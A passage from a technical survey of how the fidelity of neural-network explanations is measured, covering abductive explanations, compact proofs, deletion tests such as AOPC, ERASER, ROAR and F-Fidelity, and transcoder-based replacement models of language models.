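VeriX took about three minutes per digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign, even though the networks were small. The digit network had only two hidden layers of 10 units each. To handle larger networks, Wu and colleagues used a faster check that passes bounds from layer to layer without a complete search. Like the methods of Gallant and Thrun, it never accepts a false guarantee but can miss a true one, and every miss adds an unnecessary pixel to the explanation. On the small digit network, the faster check raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels. The largest network they explained with it had 106,416 ReLUs, and one explanation took nearly two and a half hours.

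That is several thousand times as many units as the networks of 2018 had, but modern language models have billions of weights. Recent work on abductive explanations also covers much simpler models, such as the simplified graph networks behind the 2026 rule sets for Cora and PubMed. Those rule sets combine abductive explanations into a short list of global rules, which raises the older question of how often the list agrees with the model.

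### Converting a network into a tree

A whole ReLU network can also be described exactly. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, passing on its net input unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) use this to build a decision tree with the same output as the network on every input. The tree works through the network layer by layer, and each test checks whether one hidden unit is on.

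The exact conversion to a tree has 100% fidelity by construction, so Nguyen and colleagues also compare methods by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The tree can be very large, because a single layer of 20 units with five inputs can divide the input space into as many as 21,700 regions, each with its own weighted sum. Its tests are also harder to read than Trepan's, since each one compares a weighted sum of many features with a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' second algorithm, which learns part of the tree from examples, produced the most compact trees but preserved fidelity less well than the exact conversion. This trade-off fits Thrun's doubt that a rule set can be both compact and accurate.

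### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to grade an explanation of a network's internal workings. They prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, using the explanation to shorten the proof, and don't try to prove the explanation itself. If the explanation is good, a short proof should still give a bound close to the true accuracy.

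Their networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 8,300 weights each. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. They examined the weights and found that the attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and that the networks then copy the number with the most attention.

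Without any explanation, a proof has to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. With part of the explanation, it is enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers, because if the network is right on the relevant ones, it must also be right on the mixtures. Using more of the explanation makes the proof shorter still:

| Cases the proof goes through | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
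|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Each proof assumes the worst possible behaviour from the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The figure of 70.2% therefore measures how much the explanation and the proof technique leave open. It doesn't mean that the network might be wrong on 30% of inputs, since the first proof rules that out.

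It is hard to separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of the proof built on it. One improvement in how the proof bounds a sum raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, although the amount of the network left unexplained stayed about the same. A low figure can therefore come from a weak proof of a good explanation. Gross and colleagues have some evidence that the explanation matters too. Some of their proofs use a shortcut that treats the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length that used this shortcut, the proved accuracy was higher for networks in which the shortcut was closer to the truth. In the clearest case, how close it was accounted for 41% of the variation in proved accuracy.

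The longest inputs Gross and colleagues tried had 20 numbers. Checking every input would have taken $2^{148}$ operations, far beyond any computer, but the proof based on three numbers established an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Deeper networks are harder to prove things about. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about each, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Thrun's method misses true rules for the same reason, since it also allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, some networks may have no compact proof even when people understand them fairly well.

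*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism, and lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025. Researchers in rule extraction had judged the same two qualities by fidelity and the number of rules.

Gross and colleagues don't cite Thrun, and neither do *VeriX* or the 2018 paper on abductive explanations by Ignatiev and colleagues. Ignatiev and colleagues trace their approach to work on logic from 1989 and 1991, and believed they were the first to apply it to explaining machine learning. The other two papers draw on research into verifying neural networks, which grew rapidly from around 2017. Some of that research uses "interval bound propagation", which calculates intervals layer by layer, as Gallant did.

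## Deletion tests for feature attributions

The fidelity formula compares a rule's outputs with the model's. An attribution has no outputs to compare, because it only scores the features of one input. For a picture, the scores usually form a heat map in which brighter pixels mattered more. The map may indicate that a dog's ears mattered more than the grass, but it doesn't predict how the model would classify another picture. Researchers therefore test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes.

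This gap matters because attributions are so common. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. Feature scores were the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions. One paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heat maps that looked sensible, and one in five tested its explanations on users. Nauta and colleagues sorted the quantitative tests from 361 papers under twelve properties of a good explanation, whereas Andrews and colleagues had used four criteria in 1995. Agreement with the model is now one measure among many, and it can be computed only for explanations that produce outputs.

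### Pixel flipping

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, believed they were the first to ask how to judge a heat map objectively. A map that looks right can still be uninformative. For example, one that highlights the whole of a handwritten 3 doesn't show why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9. A better map would also highlight the gaps on the left, where an 8 would have ink.

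Their test divides the picture into small squares and ranks them by the heat map. It replaces the highest-ranked square with random colours, runs the network again, then replaces the next square, and so on. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the network's score for the class it originally predicted, the result is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr) \right\rangle$$

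where the angle brackets mean an average over all pictures. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". It is high when the score falls early, which should happen if the map ranks the important squares first. The procedure extends an earlier test that flipped single black-or-white pixels, and people often call both versions pixel flipping.

Samek and colleagues tested three kinds of heat map on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, replacing up to 100 squares of each picture (15.7% of it) in the order given by the heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it, did best on all three collections. Gradient-based maps, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse than a random order on one collection. All five researchers had helped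 to develop LRP, though they left the networks as others had trained them and didn't tune LRP's settings.

They also compared the sizes of the heat maps as compressed image files, reasoning that a good map should highlight only the relevant parts. This measured an explanation's simplicity, as counting rules did in the 1990s. LRP's files were the smallest.

### Causes that work together

Removing features one at a time can miss those that affect the output only in combination. In Craven's five-input unit, when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the total is $6 + 4 + 4 - 9 = 5$, so the unit fires. Flipping $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_5$ alone lowers the total to 1, and the unit still fires. Flipping any two of them lowers it to −3 and switches the unit off. A test that flips single inputs would therefore find no effect for these three, the same result as for $x_4$, which has no effect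 at all.

Pixel flipping keeps earlier changes in place, so it can detect joint effects, but only in some flipping orders. The table gives the AOPC for three rankings of the five inputs when the test flips the most important input first and when it flips the least important first. In the second version, a lower score is better because flipping unimportant inputs should barely change the output.

| Ranking, most important first | AOPC, most important flipped first | AOPC, least important flipped first |
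|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_5, x_4$ | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| $x_1, x_4, x_2, x_3, x_5$ | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| $x_4, x_2, x_3, x_5, x_1$ | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The second ranking puts the irrelevant $x_4$ above three inputs that matter, yet it gets a perfect score in the first test. Flipping $x_1$ switches the unit off, and no later flip can switch it back on, so the rest of the ranking doesn't affect the score. Flipping the lowest-ranked inputs first reveals the mistake.

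### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two directions into a pair of measures, following earlier work by Yu and others. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects from a text $x$, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to the class $j$ it predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

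Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words disappear, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so despite its name it should be low. On Craven's unit, with flipping as the form of removal, the measures give:

| Selected inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 0 |
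| All five | 1 | 0 |

Three selections are fully comprehensive even though they omit an input the unit needs or include one it doesn't. Sufficiency is a stricter test. The smallest selection in the table that passes both tests, $x_1, x_2, x_3$, is one of the three rules Craven wrote for this unit. Selecting the whole input also passes both, so the scores mean little without the length of the selection. Sufficiency also tries only one replacement for the omitted inputs, whereas an anchor's precision averages over many replacements and an abductive explanation must hold for all of them.

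When an explanation scores every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They did this for seven collections of text in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify the right answer. These are the results for film reviews, with random scores as a baseline. Attention here means the weights a network assigns to words while processing them.

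| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME scored best on both deletion measures, but the words it selected matched the human choices barely better than random words did. Attention matched the human choices best but had the weakest comprehensiveness of the three methods, excluding random selection.

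The random row is essential for interpreting the others. On a fact-checking collection, attention and random scores both got 0.122 for sufficiency, a result that might have looked respectable for attention without the baseline. For comprehensiveness, attention got 0.037 and random scores got 0.034.

Sufficiency can also be negative. On one set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's figure was −0.154, meaning the model was on average more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full passage. If the aim is to reproduce the model's original output, overshooting by 0.154 is as bad as falling short by the same amount, but under the "lower is better" rule the overshoot is an excellent result.

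### Faithfulness and plausibility

The split between LIME and attention fits the distinction between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning, and plausible ones, which convince people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wanted researchers to draw this distinction explicitly. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case for a judge who relies on a program's prediction of reoffending, because the judge would believe it.

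They therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out comparing explanations with the correct answers or with the words people marked, since an explanation should work equally well for the model's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 table had already shown how badly a description can do on such mistakes.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, even though none of the maps reflected how the model reached its answer.

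The paper also groups existing tests by their assumptions. If an explanation is a model, such as a decision tree, researchers can measure fidelity in the 1995 sense. Deletion tests for heat maps assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. Craven's unit violates it, because the effect of $x_2$ depends on $x_3$ and $x_5$.

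They mainly objected that researchers treated faithfulness as all or nothing and kept finding counterexamples. They called for a graded measure to determine when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for some tasks or some regions of the input. Rule extraction had used graded measures of fidelity from the start, and Trepan had estimated fidelity separately for each leaf.

They list "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "trustworthy" and several other terms that authors had used for roughly the same thing. They trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book on the foundations of mathematics and credit the LIME paper with reinforcing the term.

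### What "fidelity" means for graph networks

In research on graph networks, which classify things like molecules from their atoms and bonds, "fidelity" came to mean the result of a deletion test. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines Fidelity+ as the change in prediction after removing the part of the graph that an explanation marks as important, and Fidelity− as the change after keeping only that part. Fidelity+ is the same measure as comprehensiveness, and Fidelity− is the same as sufficiency. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) traces Fidelity+ to a 2019 paper by Pope and others, and interprets the two as measures of necessity and sufficiency. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) continues this usage.

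"Fidelity" now refers to measures with nearly opposite scales. A score of 0.05 would be very poor for extracted rules, poor for Fidelity+ and very good for Fidelity−.

Some versions also bring the correct answers back in. *GInX-Eval* (2023) and the malware paper define the measures relative to the true label $y$, as do Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, whose formula is

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl(\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i) = y_i\bigr] - \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i \setminus m_i) = y_i\bigr]\Bigr)$$

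where $m_i$ is the part that the explanation marks and each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. This is a fall in accuracy, not a change in the model's answers. Suppose a two-class network is wrong on 10% of graphs, and removing the marked part reverses its answer every time. The explanation has found what the output depends on in every case, but Fid⁺ is only $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right and counts against the explanation. The 2025 paper on multi-agent coordination avoids this by comparing the model's outputs with each other and taking the absolute difference.

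Fidelity+ can give a worse explanation a higher score even when the network is accurate. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) took graphs with known correct explanations and removed edges from those explanations. Fidelity+ should have fallen steadily as more edges were removed, but in one data set it rose at first and was highest when half the correct edges were missing.

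### Infidelity

An attribution can make predictions after all if one reads its scores as a forecast of how the output will change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, based a measure on this reading:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the predicted drop in output, found by multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding the results. The measure is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, so zero is perfect. It closely resembles LIME's loss, but compares changes in output instead of the outputs themselves. In effect, it returns to the older test of agreement with the model, but only near one input.

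As with LIME, someone has to choose the neighbourhood, and the choice can decide which explanation scores better. This example uses Craven's unit with the same input as before, and each flip counts as a change of 1. One explanation gives a score of 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to everything else. Another gives 0.54 to $x_1$, 0.29 to each of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_5$, and 0.04 to $x_4$.

| Explanation | Infidelity, one random flip | Infidelity, each input flipped with probability ½ |
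|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ and the other three | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The first explanation is perfect for single flips, even though it omits three of the inputs that matter. The second is the best possible for random sets of flips, but it gives the irrelevant $x_4$ a small score, which helps make up for the formula's lack of a constant term. So the explanation with the lowest infidelity can still contain obvious mistakes.

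Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods are each optimal for some choice of the perturbation $I$. Gradients are optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and SHAP's Shapley values are optimal for random sets of features drawn with particular weights. A low infidelity may therefore mean only that the evaluator used the perturbation a method was built for. When they removed squares from small photographs, attributions optimized for squares had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for plain gradients. With SHAP's own perturbation, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

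A small human study had the same limitation. Each picture showed a bird or a frog on one side and a caption on the other. One model relied on the image and another on the caption, and 16 people had to tell from an explanation which half a model used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution optimized for infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with three gradient-based ones. But the optimized attribution was computed by removing one half of the picture or the other, so it directly tested which half the model used, the same thing participants had to identify.

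Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Since a stable explanation can still be useless, they asked whether lowering sensitivity must reduce fidelity. Averaging each gradient-based explanation over noisy copies of the input usually improved both measures and made neither worse. But the attribution with the lowest infidelity on ImageNet also had the highest sensitivity.

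### Removing pixels and retraining

A picture with a tenth of its squares scrambled is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the information in those squares is missing. Trepan had a similar problem when it queried the network on impossible combinations of telephone measurements.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because pictures with deleted pixels are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost are due to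 missing information.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this. It removes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest from all the training and test pictures, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A good attribution should cause a large fall. The researchers applied it to 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each setting. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Some of the ImageNet results were:

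| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

In the first column, three popular methods are worse than a random ranking. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the picture, is far better. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the popular methods were no better than guessing and that VarGrad and one similar method were important advances.

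The second column suggests the opposite, with the three popular methods beating the random ranking and VarGrad falling ten points below it. Hooker and colleagues reasonably put less weight on the reverse test because most methods scored within a narrow range, but the reversal still needs an explanation.

When Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels, a network given only the top 10% is right 70.4% of the time, and one given only the bottom 10% is right 68.2% of the time. Both do better than a network given a random 10%. One possible reason is that the pattern of missing pixels carries information. If an attribution follows the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize, which can make a good attribution look bad. A 2022 paper by Rong and others identified this problem, which Zheng and colleagues describe as information leakage.

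The shape of the map also matters, because a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found that accuracy held up for some methods until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, which matched them when the researchers smoothed its map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR, which by then many researchers had adopted as a benchmark.

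### Whose features does retraining test?

The basic objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information.

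The second possibility can make a correct attribution fail the test. Suppose two features are always equal and a model uses only the first. The correct attribution assigns all the importance to the first feature. When that feature is removed, the retrained model uses the second instead, so accuracy stays the same and the attribution gets no credit under ROAR.

An artificial example in the paper, meant to support retraining, can also serve as an argument against it. Each case has 16 features:

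$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features contain information about the label. The researchers then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing these features without retraining quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until the researchers began removing the informative features.

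The first result, a fall in accuracy that Hooker and colleagues treat as an error, probably reflected the original model's real dependence on the features that the test removed. All 16 features contain the noise $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal. A linear model can estimate that noise from the 12 uninformative features and subtract it from the other four. Retraining instead showed that a new model could perform well without the removed features.

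Both facts can be useful, and choosing between them resembles Zhou's choice between explaining a network and using it to learn about the data. ROAR suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements contain information about a disease, but it is much less suitable for an auditor who must find out what a particular program uses.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Other repairs try to make the altered inputs less strange while staying closer to the original model. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) includes pixel-flipping experiments and fills the gaps left by removed pixels with a simple inpainting program that continues the surrounding colours.

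Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune the original model on inputs with random parts removed, so that it adapts to missing features. These removals don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak information about the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every method. The test then removes a random subset of the features that an explanation marks, and never removes more of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

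To check the measure itself, they needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They took a heat map from an established method and mixed in increasing amounts of noise. If more noise means a worse explanation, Fid⁺ should fall with every step, which gives a rank correlation of −1 between noise and score. For one type of heat map on a collection of small photographs, the correlations were:

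| Test | Correlation between noise and Fid⁺ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 |

The two older tests ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with noisier maps scoring higher. F-Fidelity got the direction right but not the full order. The problem varies greatly with the data. On sentences from film reviews, both ordinary removal and F-Fidelity ranked the explanations perfectly. On the photographs, the version that keeps the marked pixels also ranked them correctly in every test.

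The check depends on the original heat map being good, because noise might not make a poor one worse. The model with extra training also differs from the original, though presumably less than a model trained from scratch would.

### How well the tests agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used methods from psychological testing to check whether the many versions of these tests give similar answers. They define fidelity as how well an explanation "agrees with the way the model actually works", which is close to the wording used in the 1990s. But their paper cites none of the earlier work on rule extraction, and neither do the papers by Hooker and colleagues and by Jacovi and Goldberg.

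One study tested four attribution methods on a small network that sorted photographs into ten classes. As a control, it included an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the network. The study measured AOPC in both orders, and a "faithfulness" score, which is the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing that pixel alone. It computed each measure with pixels replaced by the average colour, and again with random colours.

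The ranking of the methods depended on the order in which pixels were removed. SHAP and a gradient-based method did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, the gradient-based method came last and the edge detector was one of the two best. An edge detector gives low importance to large patches of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour destroys little information. A high score in that test can therefore reflect a property of photographs rather than of the network.

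The rankings also changed from picture to picture. To measure this, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pictures about the order of the methods and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had made the rankings look more consistent by reliably coming last. A method that wins on average may thus be a poor choice for the particular picture someone needs to understand.

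Correlations between the measures were mostly weak as well. The single-pixel score correlated with AOPC, when the most important pixels were replaced first, at 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. This is less surprising given Craven's unit, where single and cumulative flips legitimately give different results. Even the same test with two different replacement colours gave correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

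For SHAP, the two orders of removal had a correlation of 0.77, more likely because some pictures are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed first than because the two orders agree about the heat maps. A good heat map should have a high AOPC in one order and a low AOPC in the other, so agreement would make the correlation negative if it was computed from the raw scores.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network show only that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise developers to test a method with several measures and investigate why the results vary. This is hard to do when the measures conflict, because no one has a correct heat map to compare them against. Developers could at least state which features they removed, in what order, and what they replaced them with, because each of these choices changed the ranking in at least one of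 the experiments.

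## Replacement models and circuits in language models

Unlike attributions, some explanations of language models produce their own outputs, and researchers again report how closely these match the original model's outputs. One approach replaces parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret. Another switches off everything except the parts that seem to matter for a task.

### Features instead of neurons

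A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons, process each position separately. These neurons are hard to interpret individually because many respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons that it shares with other concepts.

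A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at some point in the network from a large set of new units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a word or a topic. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features. A heavier penalty gives a sparser description that usually matches the network less well.

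Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ their weights. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million, with 235 active.

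### Agreement on half of the tokens

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model substitutes the transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP output and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's fidelity in the 1995 sense was 50%, meaning that its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

The figure is lower than Trepan's, which were mostly around 90% or higher, but the two aren't comparable. Most of Trepan's networks had only two output classes, while a language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so agreement by chance is much less likely. Ameisen and colleagues also made the test harder by excluding tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% probability.

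The test also included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly. On those prompts, the replacement model is right exactly when it agrees with the original, so the 50% is both its accuracy and its fidelity. Towell and Shavlik had a separate column for cases the network got wrong. This test has no such cases, so it can't show whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes. A separately trained language model might also agree with the original on many of these prompts, and its score would be a useful baseline. The study's baselines were a separate transcoder for each layer and the original model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero, and the cross-layer transcoder beat both.

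Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted. If each of the 17 MLPs independently had a 4% chance of spoiling the prediction, the prediction would be unspoiled $0.96^{17}$, or about 50%, of the time. Errors build up similarly when a surrogate drives a car, but over time rather than across layers.

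### An exact copy for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

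Even an untrained transcoder would achieve this agreement, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the explanation is good. A better measure is how much of the calculation goes through features rather than through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

The researchers measure this on an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the prompt's tokens, features and error terms influence one another and the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

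Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 80%, because both nodes get 80% of their input from sources other than error terms. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%. Adding another feature with the same split to the chain would lower the replacement score to 51% and leave completeness at 80%.

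Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one prompt:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length could explain most of the difference in the replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the published replacement scores.

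The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count whatever passed through them as error. For one prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. Craven's curves showed a similar trade-off between fidelity and tree size.

### Does the original take the same steps?

Short paths make a graph easier to read and raise its replacement score, but the original model may not use them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these steps into features at the first layer, which misdescribes the original model if it does work through such a chain.

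A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, tests transcoders on a toy model whose true calculation is known. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, presumably because a shortcut needs fewer of them. A replacement score can therefore rise because the explanation has become less accurate.

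For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched what the graph predicted. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and compared the effects with those in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

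Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a weighted sum, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm the predicted effect. Effects that pass through several features are a better test.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph included features for Texas between the Dallas and Austin features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards the answer, which its ordinary outputs couldn't have shown.

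Other experiments matched the explanation less closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The 50% agreement figure comes from the 18-layer model, which had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku.

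Failures can be worst where an explanation is most needed. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out how attention patterns arise. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the correct option, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous with this method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

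### Loss recovered

Researchers often test one autoencoder or transcoder at a time by inserting its reconstruction into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They measure this by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Loss recovered compares the reconstruction with removing the component altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

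Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the component removed is 12.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. Loss recovered is then $8.7/9.0$, or 97%.

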